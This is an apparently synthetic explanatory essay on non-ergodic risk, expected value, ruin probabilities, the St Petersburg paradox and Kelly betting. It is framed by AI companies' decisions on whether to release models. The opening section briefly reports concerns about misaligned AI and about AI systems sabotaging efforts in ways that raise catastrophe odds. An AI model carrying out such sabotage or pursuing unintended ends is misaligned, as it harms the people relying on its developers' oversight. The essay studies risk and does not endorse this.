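# Non-ergodic risk and expected value in catastrophic AI deployment decisions

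## Expected value, time averages and ruin

A company that has trained a new AI model must decide whether to release it. Release would probably bring large benefits, such as revenue, faster research and useful help for many people. It also carries a small chance of an irreversible loss, such as the company's bankruptcy or, in the cases that most worry safety researchers, a catastrophe for civilisation. The usual way to weigh the benefits against the risk is by expected value. The company multiplies the value of each possible outcome by its probability, adds up the results, and releases the model if the total is higher than the total for holding it back. Some physicists object that this method fails when losses are final, because it averages over many imagined outcomes while the company, or civilisation, gets only one. Their objection rests on ergodicity, a concept from nineteenth-century physics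 about when an average over many parallel cases matches an average over time.

Real release decisions already have roughly this shape. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) requires the company, which makes the Claude models, to explain whether, and if so why, it believes that the benefits of its models justify their risks. The policy calls this a "risk-benefit determination" and prescribes no formula for it. These risks include existential threats, and one of the policy's thresholds concerns sabotage by AI systems that would irreversibly raise the odds of a later global catastrophe. Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) argues that "expected harm" from known misalignment (a model's tendency to pursue ends its makers did not intend) is low, and it treats irreversible threats separately from reversible ones. Axios (2026), in *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger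 "Model 2"*, reported that the company had raised its rating of misalignment risk in high-stakes situations from "very low" to "low" and had no plan to release an internal model that appeared more powerful than its top-of-the-line one. In November, Mills (2026), in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, reported that more than two dozen sources saw the gap between AI power and human control widening dangerously fast.

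### Averages over outcomes and averages over time

Suppose releasing an AI system earns a company 10 units of profit with probability 99% and bankrupts it with probability 1%, at a cost of 500 units. The *expected value* is the average of the possible outcomes, each weighted by its probability, or E[x] = Σ pᵢxᵢ, where xᵢ is an outcome and pᵢ its probability. Here it is 0.99 × 10 − 0.01 × 500 = 4.9 units, so by this measure the company should release the system.

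*Expected utility*, E[u(x)] = Σ pᵢu(xᵢ), averages how good each outcome is in the same way, and how good an outcome is need not be proportional to money. If the owners regard bankruptcy as four times as bad as losing 500 units alone, they assign it a utility of −2,000, and the sum becomes 9.9 − 20 = −10.1. This reverses the decision even though the probabilities are the same.

Neither formula includes time. Consider many separate runs of a process in which a quantity changes randomly over time, and let xᵢ(t) be its value in run i at time t. The *ensemble average* is the average across N runs at a fixed time: ⟨x⟩ = (1/N) Σᵢ xᵢ(t). The *time average* is the average over T moments in a single run: x̄ = (1/T) Σₜ xᵢ(t). This notation follows *Cooperation in a non-Ergodic World on a Network* (2024). As N grows without limit, the ensemble average approaches the expected value.

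When the two averages agree for very large N and T, the quantity is *ergodic*. For example, a thousand people who each throw one die will average about 3.5, and so will one person who throws a die a thousand times. In *Evaluating gambles using dynamics*, Peters and Gell-Mann (2014) require that the expected value stay constant over time and that the average along one run converge to it with probability one. A quantity that fails either condition is *non-ergodic*.

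Ergodicity is a property of individual quantities rather than whole situations. If a worker saves a random amount each month, their total savings are non-ergodic because the expected total keeps changing, but the amount saved each month can be ergodic. Ole Peters leads the *ergodicity economics* research programme, which replaces expected values with time averages in decision theory. Much of its work consists of finding the quantity in a given problem whose time average equals its expected value.

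### Compounding and absorbing states

Two quite different mechanisms can drive the averages apart, and it is easy to run them together.

One is compounding. Under *additive dynamics*, gains and losses are fixed amounts, and wealth after T rounds is the starting wealth plus the sum of the changes: W(T) = W(0) + ΔW₁ + … + ΔW_T. Over a long run, the average change per round approaches the expected change, so anyone who maximises expected value also does best over time. Under *multiplicative dynamics*, gains and losses are proportions of current wealth, so each round multiplies wealth by a factor: W(T) = W(0) × r₁ × … × r_T. Take a bet that either doubles or halves a player's wealth, with equal chances. The expected factor per round is (2 + ½)/2 = 1.25, so after twenty rounds the ensemble average is about 87 times the starting wealth. But a doubling and a halving cancel out, and over a long run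 they occur about equally often. After twenty rounds the median player has exactly the starting sum, and the average is high because a few players win enormous amounts.

Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum, so the long-run *growth rate* of a single run is the expected logarithm of the growth factor, ⟨ln r⟩. For the doubling-or-halving bet, this is ½ ln 2 + ½ ln ½ = 0. It is negative in the standard example in the literature, a coin flip that increases wealth by 50% or reduces it by 40%. Nearly every player's wealth shrinks towards zero in that game, while the ensemble average grows.

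The other mechanism is an *absorbing state*, one that cannot be left once entered, such as bankruptcy, destruction or extinction. This mechanism doesn't require gains to compound. A company that earns a flat 10 units per release, with a 1% chance of bankruptcy each time, has additive gains until it goes bankrupt. *Ruin* means entering an absorbing state in which nothing further can be gained. Who is ruined matters a good deal, because customers and competitors can survive a company's bankruptcy, but nobody survives human extinction.

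*Ergodicity in reinforcement learning* (Baumann, Noorani and colleagues, 2026), a tutorial on software agents that learn from rewards, distinguishes two ways ergodicity can break. A reward may depend on the rewards already collected, as in a compounding bet, or the system may have an absorbing state, so that it cannot get from every state to every other. The London Mathematical Laboratory's *Ergodicity Economics* also counts absorbing states as a kind of ergodicity breaking.

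Baumann and colleagues also define a weaker property, asymptotic ergodicity, which requires only that the two averages agree in the long run, however the system starts. They prove that rewards have this property in any system with finitely many states that is bound to settle into one final group of states without cycling. A single absorbing state that every run must eventually reach is such a group. For the company above, the ensemble average of earnings at release t is 10 × 0.99^t, which starts at 9.9 and falls toward zero. The time average along any one run is also zero, because every run eventually ends in bankruptcy. The two averages therefore differ early on but agree in the limit, whereas in the doubling-or-halving bet the gap between expected wealth and the median player's wealth keeps widening.

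In the ruin case, then, an early expected value misleads when someone projects it forward as if it would last. That is a narrower fault than the word "non-ergodic" suggests. The problem is deeper when there are two absorbing states. Suppose a technology leads either to disaster, with probability 10%, or to lasting safety worth 10 units a year. The ensemble average settles at 9 units a year, but each individual run settles at either 10 or zero.

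The mechanisms overlap in one case, when a multiplicative gamble can wipe out a player's entire wealth. The growth factor for that outcome is zero, and zero wealth is an absorbing state. Because the logarithm of zero is minus infinity, the growth rate is also minus infinity, however unlikely the wipe-out is.

### Surviving repeated exposure

The *hazard*, p, is the probability of ruin at each exposure, given survival so far. Each exposure therefore multiplies a company's chance of survival by 1 − p. The chance of surviving two exposures is (1 − p)², and the chance of surviving n is (1 − p)^n. The chance of ruin within n exposures is 1 − (1 − p)^n.

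| Hazard per exposure | Ruin within 10 exposures | Within 100 | Within 1,000 | Within 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 9.6% | 63.4% | 99.996% | over 99.999% |
| 0.1% | 1.0% | 9.5% | 63.2% | 99.995% |
| 0.01% | 0.1% | 1.0% | 9.5% | 63.2% |

The figures along each diagonal are nearly equal because, for small p, (1 − p)^n is close to e^(−pn), which depends only on the product of hazard and number of exposures. A hundred exposures at 1% are about as dangerous as ten thousand at 0.01%. With a hazard of 1%, the chance of survival drops below one half at the 69th exposure.

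All this assumes that the hazard stays constant. If it changes, the chance of surviving n releases is (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)…(1 − pₙ), which can stay well above zero however many releases there are. For example, if the hazard starts at 1% and halves with every release, the chance of surviving an unlimited number of releases is about 98%. Repetition makes ruin nearly certain only if the hazard does not fall fast enough. The hazard from AI releases could plausibly fall fast enough or fail to. Developers may learn to build safer models, and each uneventful release is some evidence that the hazard was low all along, but more capable models may also bring new dangers.

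### Three claims against expected value

The charge that expected value understates the cost of ruin bundles together three claims, which need separate answers.

One is that expected value counts money or output when it ought to count welfare. As a complaint about expected *value* this is correct, and it is old. In 1713 Nicolas Bernoulli described a gamble, now known as the St Petersburg paradox, whose expected payout is infinite although hardly anyone would pay much to play it. Daniel Bernoulli's answer became expected-utility theory. Peters and Adamou (2018), in *The time interpretation of expected utility theory*, set out its procedure:

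1. List everything that could happen under each action.
2. Attach a probability and a change in wealth to each event.
3. Specify a utility function.
4. Average the changes in utility for each action.
5. Take the action with the highest average.

Decision-makers can set the utility of ruin as low as they judge it to be, as with the entry of −2,000 above, but the theory does not supply that number. Two boards with different utility functions can reach opposite decisions on the same evidence without either violating the theory.

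Another objection is that expected value scores a single step and ignores the future. Peters and Gell-Mann raise it against economists' habit of treating gambles as one-shot affairs: "If we lose our house, we cannot bet the house again." This is a real mistake. Suppose the company plans a thousand releases, each worth 4.9 units when evaluated alone, which suggests a total of 4,900. But the company reaches later releases only if it survives the earlier ones, and its chance of surviving each is 0.99. The expected total is therefore 4.9 × (1 + 0.99 + 0.99² + …), which can never exceed 4.9/0.01 = 490. A risk-free alternative that earns 1 unit per release looks worse at every step but earns 1,000 over the thousand releases. Calculating expected value over the whole sequence corrects the mistake. Expected-utility theory already allows this, since an "outcome" can be an entire history.

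The remaining claim, and the one most particular to ergodicity economics, is that averaging over possible histories is itself the error, because nobody experiences the average. The thousand-release plan has an expected total of 490, but its median history ends in bankruptcy at the 69th release with a total of 180, and about two histories in five finish with a net loss. Peters and Adamou describe the ensemble as a collection of "imagined possible worlds", only one of which comes about, and ask what would ever deliver its average to the decision-maker. Peters had written more provocatively in *Menger 1934 revisited* (2011) that the ensemble average "assumes an infinite number of parallel universes".

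The ergodicity economists themselves limit this claim in two ways. First, a large group that actually shares its gains and losses receives close to the average, so an insurer with many independent clients has good reason to use expected values. A civilisation has nobody to share its losses with, so this argument gives it little reason to do the same. Second, Peters and Adamou show that maximising expected utility and maximising long-run growth favour the same action whenever the utility function matches the dynamics, with linear utility for additive dynamics and logarithmic utility for multiplicative ones.

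Time averages are also of limited use when a single decision could end everything. Peters grants in *Menger 1934 revisited* that they are practically meaningful only if a system has time to explore its possibilities, and Peters and Gell-Mann write that they did not develop their methods for a bet after which the player drops dead. An AI release that might end everything looks like that bet. Defenders of expected utility deny that the theory assumes ergodicity. They regard it as a way to rank uncertain options consistently, not to forecast the outcome of any single run. If they are right, the fact that nobody experiences the average outcome is not an objection to the theory.

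## A coin that gains 50% or loses 40%

The case for ergodicity economics usually starts with one gamble. A player with $100 tosses a fair coin. Heads increases the player's current wealth by 50%, and tails reduces it by 40%. In *The infamous coin toss*, Peters suggests stopping a lecture at this point to ask who would play, since some people say yes and others no. The expected wealth after one toss is ½ × $150 + ½ × $60 = $105, so someone who goes by expected value should accept the gamble every time it is offered.

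After two tosses, a player who started with $100 has $225 if both were heads, $90 if one was heads and the other tails, and $36 if both were tails. The player loses money in three of the four equally likely sequences, but the average across all four is $110.25, which is 5% growth compounded twice.

### A few players account for the mean

After T tosses with k heads, a player has 1.5^k × 0.6^(T−k) times the starting sum. The mean of this multiple over all sequences is 1.05^T. A typical player throws about as many heads as tails, and one head and one tail together multiply wealth by 1.5 × 0.6 = 0.9, so a typical player's wealth shrinks by about 5.1% per toss (√0.9 ≈ 0.949).

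| Tosses | Mean (multiple of the stake) | Median (multiple of the stake) | Players ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.10 | 0.90 | 25% |
| 10 | 1.63 | 0.59 | 38% |
| 100 | 131 | 0.005 | 14% |
| 1,000 | 1.5 × 10²¹ | 1.3 × 10⁻²³ | 0.014% |

The mean and the median separate because each toss multiplies a player's wealth. One more head in place of a tail makes the final wealth 1.5/0.6 = 2.5 times as large. Just above 50 heads in 100 tosses, an outcome with one more head is only slightly rarer, so the richer group adds more to the mean than the poorer one. This holds up to about 71 heads, after which each additional head makes the outcome more than 2.5 times as rare. A player with 71 heads ends with 1.17 million times the stake. About one player in 62,000 gets 71 or more heads, and these players account for more than half of the mean.

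In *ergodicity economics a primer*, the blogger Collins simulated 10,000 players who each started with $100 and tossed the coin 100 times. Their mean wealth at the end was $16,697, but the median was 52 cents, and 86% finished with less than they had started with. The simulation happened to include one very lucky player who finished with $117 million, which requires exactly 71 heads. That player held 70% of the total wealth. The mean of the other 9,999 is about $4,980, well below the theoretical mean of $13,150. When Collins extended the game to 1,000 tosses, the mean fell to $24, while the theoretical mean is about 10²³ dollars.

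A group must be very large for its average to match the mean, and the required size grows exponentially with the number of tosses. Peters and Adamou (2018), in *The sum of log-normal variates in geometric Brownian motion*, worked this out for a continuous version of the coin. In this model, the mean grows at a rate μ and random shocks have variance σ² per unit of time, while a single run grows at μ − σ²/2 in the long term. With μ = 0.05 and σ² = 0.2, the two rates are 5% and −5%, close to the coin's. The luckiest of N players begins to dominate the average at about time 2 ln N/σ². For 10,000 players that is 92 rounds, which fits Collins's result at 100. Doubling the group delays this by about seven rounds, and delaying it to round 1,000 would take about 10⁴³ players.

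Peters and Klein (2012), in *Ergodicity breaking in geometric Brownian motion*, proved that the average wealth of any fixed number of players eventually grows, or shrinks, at the single-run rate. The main step of the proof is that a group's average can't exceed the wealth of its luckiest member. That member's accumulated luck grows roughly with the square root of time, while the drag of σ²/2 grows in proportion to time and so overtakes it.

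All of this assumes that players keep their own winnings. If two players pool their money after every toss and share it equally, they lose about 0.2% a toss over the long run instead of 5%. Three players who do this gain about 1.6% a toss.

### The ergodicity transformation

Ergodicity economists argue that a lone player who decides by expected wealth is averaging the wrong quantity. Peters and Gell-Mann determine the right quantity from how the gamble repeats.

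If the player always gains $50 or loses $40, regardless of wealth, the dynamics are additive. The changes in wealth are therefore ergodic, with an expected value of $5 per toss.

With proportional stakes, the changes in wealth are no longer ergodic, because their distribution depends on current wealth. The player can win $50 or lose $40 on the first toss, but after a head the amounts are $75 and $60. Changes in the logarithm of wealth are ergodic, because heads always raises ln x by ln 1.5 = 0.405 and tails always lowers it by 0.511, whatever the player has. Their expected value is −0.053 per toss, which corresponds to the same shrinkage factor of 0.949.

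The function of wealth whose changes are ergodic is the *ergodicity transformation*, v(x). It is v(x) = x for additive dynamics and v(x) = ln x for multiplicative dynamics. Having found it, the player chooses the option with the highest expected change in v. For the coin with fixed stakes that is +5, so the player should accept. For the coin with proportional stakes it is −0.053, and the player should refuse. (A player free to stake only part of their wealth could make the growth rate positive, but this offer is all or nothing.)

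The first toss has the same outcomes and probabilities in both games, so examining it alone would not reveal how they differ. After 100 tosses, 86% of players are ahead in the fixed-stakes game, if they are allowed to go into debt along the way, compared with 14% in the proportional game.

Because v always rises with wealth, a player with more v has more money. The reason to maximise the expected change in v is that, as time passes, the probability that this choice leaves the player richer than the alternative approaches one, whatever the player's attitude to risk. How long this takes depends on the gamble. After 100 tosses of the proportional game, one in seven of the players who accepted is still better off than those who refused.

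### From the St Petersburg gamble to the foundations of economics

The St Petersburg gamble also has a mean dominated by rare, large payouts. In Daniel Bernoulli's version, the player tosses a fair coin until it lands heads, and receives 2^(n−1) dollars if the first head comes on toss n. This has probability (½)^n, so every possible value of n adds 50 cents to the expected payout. Because n has no limit, the expected payout is infinite. Yet half of all players receive $1, and Peters (2010) recounts in *The time resolution of the St. Petersburg paradox* that people rarely offer more than $10 for a ticket. The expected payout is also infinite only if the bank can pay any amount. With payouts capped at a billion dollars, it is about $15.

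Gabriel Cramer proposed in 1728 that people value money by its square root. Ten years later Bernoulli argued that an extra dollar is worth less the more a person already has, in inverse proportion, which leads to a logarithm. His own formula treated the cost of the ticket separately from the payout. Laplace tidied this up in 1814 without comment, and his version is the one economists use. For a player with wealth w and a ticket that costs c, it is the expected change in log wealth:

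Σ (½)^n [ln(w − c + 2^(n−1)) − ln w]

By this rule someone with $500 should pay at most about $5.47, and someone with $500,000 about $10.44. Both prices look sensible.

In 1934 the mathematician Karl Menger designed a lottery for which the rule fails. It pays a player with wealth w an amount w·e^(2^n) − w with probability (½)^n, so a free ticket raises log wealth by 2^n. Each term in the expected gain in log wealth is then (½)^n × 2^n = 1, and the sum is again infinite. Menger concluded that utility must have an upper limit, which rules out the logarithm. Paul Samuelson, Kenneth Arrow and Harry Markowitz all accepted his argument.

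In *Menger 1934 revisited*, Peters (2011) answers that Menger left out the price of the ticket. The lottery's smallest payout is about 6.4 times the player's wealth, so a player can lose money only by borrowing heavily to buy the ticket. At a price of 7.4 times the player's wealth, the worst outcome is bankruptcy, and the logarithm of zero cancels any attraction the lottery had. The rule therefore sets a maximum price, which refutes the idea that a player with logarithmic utility would pay any price. But the maximum is peculiar, because a player should apparently borrow to pay any price just below it, even though this leaves them with almost nothing half the time. Peters defends this advice only for players who will meet equivalent lotteries again and so can recover.

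Peters's own solution of the original paradox derives Laplace's formula differently. Each round multiplies wealth by r = (w − c + payout)/w. Averaging r over parallel players gives infinity, but multiplying the factors along one player's history and taking the T-th root gives a finite number whose logarithm is exactly the sum above. Only the logarithm follows from Peters's premise about how wealth grows, whereas Bernoulli relied on a premise about how people feel about money and thought Cramer's square root would work nearly as well.

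Peters and Gell-Mann extended the method from this lottery to gambles in general in a 2016 paper in *Chaos*. Peters made a much larger claim in *The ergodicity problem in economics*, published in *Nature Physics* in 2019. He wrote that economists make "a pernicious error" by assuming ergodicity at a crucial place in the foundations of their field, and that they have used psychology to cover up the resulting bad predictions. He suggests that two people who seem to them timid and bold may be doing the same thing in different circumstances, one facing multiplicative dynamics and the other additive. He doesn't claim the mathematics is new, and credits William Whitworth, who connected geometric means to gambling in 1870, and John Kelly, who published his betting rule in 1956.

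Economists objected strongly. The Tinbergen Institute's *Views of fellows Peter Wakker and Tong Wang on the ergodicity problem* (2020) announced a reply in the same journal that attributes the whole programme to elementary misunderstandings. The positive case is still attractive because an outsider can often check whether someone's gains and losses are fixed amounts or proportions, whereas expected-utility theory lets people have any utility function. If people maximise growth, their apparent taste for risk should change when the dynamics change, which an experiment can test.

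### Which utility functions match which dynamics

Linear and logarithmic utility are only two cases. In the September 2026 revision of their paper on expected-utility theory, Peters and Adamou derive a general mapping. They begin with a utility function u(x) and suppose that utility itself drifts upward at a constant rate α, with random shocks of constant size β:

du = α dt + β dW

Here dW is a small random step with mean zero. Changes in u are then ergodic by construction. Writing wealth as a function of utility, x(u), and applying the standard rule for transforming random processes (Itô's lemma) gives the wealth dynamics that correspond to u:

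dx = [α x′(u) + ½β² x″(u)] dt + β x′(u) dW

This works for any utility function with a smooth enough inverse. Under the resulting dynamics, maximising expected utility is the same as maximising long-run growth. The last term shows how strongly wealth fluctuates at each level.

| Utility function | Size of fluctuations in wealth | Economists' label for the person |
|---|---|---|
| x | The same at every level | Risk-neutral |
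| √x | Proportional to √x | Risk-averse |
| ln x | Proportional to x | More risk-averse |
| e^x | Shrinks as e^(−x) | Risk-seeking |

In the exponential case, fluctuations are large for the poor and tiny for the rich, so anyone who reaches high wealth tends to stay there. Taking big risks while poor therefore makes wealth grow fastest, even though it looks reckless.

Going from dynamics to a utility function is harder. If wealth follows dx = a(x) dt + b(x) dW, Peters and Adamou show that a matching utility function exists only when

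a(x) = b(x) × [α/β + b′(x)/2]

Even an ordinary saver's wealth can fail to meet this condition. If someone saves a fixed amount s from each month's salary and holds the money in shares, then a(x) = s + μx and b(x) = σx. The right-hand side is then proportional to x, but the left-hand side isn't unless s is zero. So no function of this saver's wealth makes the two theories agree in the way the mapping requires.

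The mapping between utility functions and dynamics also makes the theory harder to test. Nearly any smooth utility function corresponds to some dynamics, so a growth-maximiser could have produced almost any pattern of choices. Those choices can contradict the theory only when the dynamics are known independently, which is why laboratory experiments that control the dynamics matter so much.

### Payments at uncertain times

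The mapping fails altogether for *time lotteries*, gambles in which the player knows how much money they will receive but not when. *Risk Preferences in Time Lotteries* (Berman and Kirstein, 2021) compares two ways to score them.

Suppose a lottery pays $100 after either one month or nine, with equal chances. A player who repeats it many times waits five months per payment on average, so the time average is $20 a month, the same as from a guaranteed $100 every five months. The ensemble average is the expected value of the monthly rate, ½ × $100 + ½ × $11.11 = $55.56 a month. No player earns at that rate over a long run, because quick payments take up less of the player's time than slow ones.

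For the coin, a suitable function of wealth made the two averages equal. Here the uncertainty is in the denominator, which a function of wealth doesn't affect. To make the averages equal for this lottery, the $100 would have to count as a gain of 36. If the possible dates were four and six months, it would have to count as 96. The function would have to depend on the dates as well as the money, so it would no longer be a utility function of wealth.

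A player who maximises the time average should be indifferent between the lottery and the certain date, whereas the standard theory, which discounts later payments, implies that everyone should prefer the lottery. Berman and Kirstein reanalysed an experiment with 196 students in which the share choosing the safer timing ranged from 37% to 73% across ten questions. This is evidence against the standard theory, but it supports the time-average theory only weakly, because indifference doesn't explain a majority of 73%. They also found that the safer option tended to become more popular as the gap between the two averages widened, which neither theory predicts. In the studies they cite, a wide range of other species consistently prefer the uncertain delay, which fits the standard theory better.

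### Decay without ruin

The proportional coin is a poor model of catastrophe in one respect, because its players never reach zero. The median player has 52 cents of the original $100 left after 100 tosses, but thirteen heads in a row would restore the full amount. Mathematically, every loss is reversible and the player can always toss again. Real money comes in whole cents, so a long enough decline does end in bankruptcy.

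The fixed-stakes version is the dangerous one, although expected value and the growth criterion both favor accepting it. A player who starts with $100 and throws three tails in a row is $20 in debt. If play stops when the money runs out, more than half of players with this starting amount eventually go broke, even though the expected gain is $5 on every toss. Both results assume that the player can keep playing with a balance below zero, which an absorbing state at zero prevents.

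Under multiplicative dynamics, any chance of a total wipe-out makes the growth rate minus infinity, and Peters accepts that his criterion therefore rules out every gamble with a non-zero chance of bankruptcy. This is cautious, but a one-in-a-million chance of losing everything gets the same growth rate as a one-in-ten chance, so a player who must take one of the two gambles can't use the growth rate to choose.

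## A gambler with a coin that lands heads 60% of the time

The player in the last section had to stake everything on the 50/40 coin or refuse it. Most gamblers and investors can choose how much to stake, and that choice can decide whether their wealth grows or shrinks. If a coin lands heads 60% of the time and a dollar staked on heads wins or loses a dollar, each dollar staked earns 20 cents on average. But a player who stakes everything on every toss goes broke at the first tail, and the chance of a tail in the first two tosses is 64%.

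### The stake that maximises growth

Let p be the probability of heads and f the fraction of wealth that the player stakes each time. Heads multiplies wealth by 1 + f and tails multiplies it by 1 − f, so the growth rate is

g(f) = p ln(1 + f) + (1 − p) ln(1 − f)

The growth rate is highest where its slope is zero:

p/(1 + f) − (1 − p)/(1 − f) = 0

Rearranging gives p(1 − f) = (1 − p)(1 + f), so f = 2p − 1. This is the *Kelly criterion* for an even-money bet. For the 60% coin, the stake is 20% of current wealth, and the growth rate is 0.6 ln 1.2 + 0.4 ln 0.8 = 0.0201, or about 2% per toss. A player with $25 stakes $5 on the first toss, then $6 after a win or $4 after a loss.

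| Stake | Growth of the mean, per toss | Long-run growth, per toss | Median after 300 tosses, from $25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 1% | 0.9% | $346 |
| 10% | 2% | 1.5% | $2,279 |
| 20% | 4% | 2.0% | $10,504 |
| 30% | 6% | 1.5% | $2,087 |
| 40% | 8% | −0.2% | $12 |
| 50% | 10% | −3.3% | Less than a cent |
| 100% | 20% | Total loss | $0 |

Raising the stake makes mean wealth grow faster, but it also increases the loss from a mix of wins and losses. One head and one tail multiply wealth by 1 − f², where f is the fraction of wealth staked. That is 0.96 at a 20% stake and 0.84 at 40%. Above a stake of about 39%, this loss outweighs the player's advantage and the long-run growth rate turns negative.

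A player can use the same method to profit from the 50/40 coin. Staking a fraction f of their wealth gains them 0.5f or loses them 0.4f, so the growth rate is ½ ln(1 + 0.5f) + ½ ln(1 − 0.4f). This is positive for any stake below half their wealth and peaks at f = 25%. At that stake, heads adds 12.5% to the player's wealth and tails removes 10%. One of each multiplies wealth by 1.125 × 0.9 = 1.0125, which is growth of about 0.6% per toss, compared with a decline of 5.1% when staking everything.

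### What Kelly and Breiman proved

In *A New Interpretation of Information Rate* (1956), John Kelly of Bell Labs applied communication theory to gambling. He imagined a gambler who receives tips over a private wire, where some of the tips are wrong. He showed that the highest possible growth rate of the gambler's money, measured in doublings per bet, equals the rate at which the wire transmits information. If 60% of the tips are right, the wire transmits 0.029 bits per tip, so the gambler can double their money about every 34 bets.

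Kelly knew that staking everything would maximise the gambler's expected capital. He called this "little comfort", because a gambler who kept doing it would go broke with probability one. He proved that, with probability one, a gambler who stakes the growth-maximising fraction will "eventually get ahead and stay ahead" of one who stakes any other fixed fraction. He left open whether varying the fraction could do better.

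Breiman's *Optimal Gambling Systems for Favorable Games* settled that question in 1961 with two theorems that cover any strategy. The first is that, as a gambler's target becomes very large, no strategy has a shorter expected time to reach it than Kelly's. The second is that the ratio of a rival's fortune to the Kelly player's approaches a finite limit as the rounds continue, and the expected value of that limit is at most one. If the rival's stakes don't eventually come close to Kelly's, the limit is zero. *Optimal strategies for repeated games* later extended these results to gambles with any range of outcomes.

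The limit on the expected ratio holds even for a player who stakes everything, whose expected fortune is higher than the Kelly player's. After one toss, this player has 2/1.2 = 1.67 times as much as the Kelly player if the coin lands heads, and nothing if it lands tails, so the expected ratio is 0.6 × 1.67 = 1. Over many tosses, this player's large winnings all come in runs where the Kelly player has also become rich, which limits the ratio.

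"Almost surely ahead in the long run" means that in practically every run there is some toss after which the Kelly player leads for good. That toss comes at a different time in each run, and there is no limit on how late it can come. With the 60% coin, the Kelly player, who stakes 20%, is ahead of a player who stakes 8% in about 70% of runs after 100 tosses, 84% after 300 and 97% after 1,000. The wait is longer for riskier bets, and *On the Extensive Number of Plays to Achieve Superior Performance* gives business ventures and speculative shares as typical cases where the long run can be "quite long".

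A deadline can also change which strategy is best. Breiman worked out how to maximise the chance of reaching a given sum within a fixed number of tosses. The best strategy does not stake a constant fraction of the gambler's money, although Kelly's stake is a good approximation when there are many tosses. Kelly described a gambler whose wife lets him bet one dollar a week but not reinvest his winnings. This gambler's gains are additive, and Kelly wrote that he should maximise expected value.

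### Sixty-one players and a $250 cap

In *Rational Decision-Making Under Uncertainty*, Haghani and Dewey (2016) had 61 people bet real money on the 60% coin. Most were economics and finance students or young professionals at finance firms. Each started with $25 and had thirty minutes, enough for about 300 tosses. On each toss, they could bet any part of their balance on heads or tails. The instructions stated the odds in bold type. Players knew the payout was capped, but they were told the cap was $250 only after placing a bet that could bring their balance to that amount.

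In Haghani and Dewey's simulations, players who always staked 10%, 15% or 20% reached the cap about 95% of the time. Only 21% of the real players did, even when counting everyone who finished with at least $200. Another 28% went bust, finishing with less than $2. The other half ended with $75 on average, and the mean payout across all players was $91.

The average stake was 15% of the player's balance, which would have been excellent if players had kept to it, but their stakes swung between too small and too large. Eighteen players bet their whole balance on a single toss. Several raised their bets after losses to win the money back, and 41 bet on tails at some point, 29 of them more than five times. Only five had heard of the Kelly criterion, and one of those five had still only broken even after about 100 tosses.

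The experiment is good evidence that people without a rule for sizing bets do it badly, even when they know the odds and have studied finance. It is much weaker evidence against expected value, because the $250 cap made staking everything a poor way to maximise the expected payout too. Three all-in wins in a row turn $25 into $200, but they happen only 21.6% of the time, so starting with three all-in bets has an expected payout of at most 0.216 × $250 = $54. Haghani and Dewey put the expected payout from steady, moderate stakes at just under $240. A player who cared only about the expected payout and roughly guessed the cap would therefore have bet cautiously.

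Without a cap, the Kelly player's expected wealth after 300 tosses is $3.2 million, but the median is only $10,504. Haghani and Dewey calculate that someone with logarithmic utility and no other savings should pay about $10,000 to play. Someone with a different utility function would pay a different price and stake a different fraction of their wealth on each toss.

### Samuelson's objection

Kelly wrote that his gambler's reason for maximising the expected logarithm of his wealth had "nothing to do with the value function which he attached to his money". The gambler used the logarithm only because it adds up over repeated bets. The economist Paul Samuelson argued for decades that this additivity gives nobody a reason to adopt the strategy.

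In *The "Fallacy" of Maximizing the Geometric Mean in Long Sequences* (2011, first published in 1971), Samuelson accepts that the Kelly player is "virtually certain" to end up richer if the sequence is long enough. He denies that this makes the strategy best for any finite number of rounds, however large. His counterexample is a player whose utility from wealth x is x^γ/γ, for any γ other than zero.

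Gabriel Cramer's square-root utility function (γ = ½) illustrates the objection. For the 60% coin, the stake that maximises the expected square root of wealth is 38.5%, however many tosses remain. This is just below the stake at which growth stops. The median player who bets this much barely gains anything, and a Kelly player will almost certainly overtake them. But each toss multiplies their expected utility by 1.0198, compared with 1.0150 for someone who has the same utility function and bets Kelly. After 300 tosses the bolder player's expected utility is about four times as high, and the gap widens with further tosses.

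The two facts are compatible because the chance of being ahead doesn't depend on the margin, and the square-root player's rare wins are enormous. In *Why We Should Not Make Mean Log of Wealth Big*, which dates from 1979, Samuelson (2011) admits that the Kelly player will probably "beat me who acts to meet my own tastes for risk", but he didn't think finishing ahead of another player was the goal.

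Kelly's defenders have largely accepted the theoretical objections to the strategy. Ziemba (2016), in *A response to Professor Paul A. Samuelson's objections to Kelly capital growth*, agrees that it maximises expected utility only for people with logarithmic utility, and that it can do very badly over any finite period. In a simulation he gives, 1,000 players each started with 1,000 and made 700 Kelly-sized bets with an average profit of 14% on the amount staked. The median player finished with 17,269 and 166 players finished with more than 100,000, but the unluckiest finished with 18. Ziemba defends Kelly on the practical grounds that it usually does very well over a long sequence of favourable bets.

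People on internet forums still disagree about whether Kelly's rule is anything more than logarithmic utility. *Extreme risk neutrality isn’t always wrong*, a post on LessWrong, argues that the rule "sneaks in" the assumption that the player wants to maximise growth. One commenter replied that the main argument for the rule is instead that, far enough into the future, it will very probably have left the player with more money than any other strategy would.

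The commenter is right that Kelly's and Breiman's theorems hold whatever the player's utility function. But choosing a strategy because it will probably come out ahead means caring more about how often one wins than about how much, and others can reasonably care about the amount. Wanting to win more often is also different from having logarithmic utility. Someone who wants the highest median wealth after a long game will bet about the same as a Kelly player, without any view on how much an extra dollar is worth. So there is more than one good reason to bet Kelly, but none of them obliges a player whose utility is linear in money to do so.

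### Linear utility and Sam Bankman-Fried

If a player values every extra dollar equally, expected utility is the same as expected wealth. Staking a fraction f of wealth w on the 60% coin gives

0.6 × w(1 + f) + 0.4 × w(1 − f) = w(1 + 0.2f)

This rises with f, so the player should stake everything. Planning over several tosses doesn't change the answer. On the last toss the best stake is everything, which makes each dollar held beforehand worth $1.20. The toss before it is the same problem with all the amounts 1.2 times as large, and so on back to the start. After ten tosses the all-in player's mean wealth is 6.2 times the starting sum, compared with 1.5 times for a Kelly player, but 994 in 1,000 all-in players have nothing.

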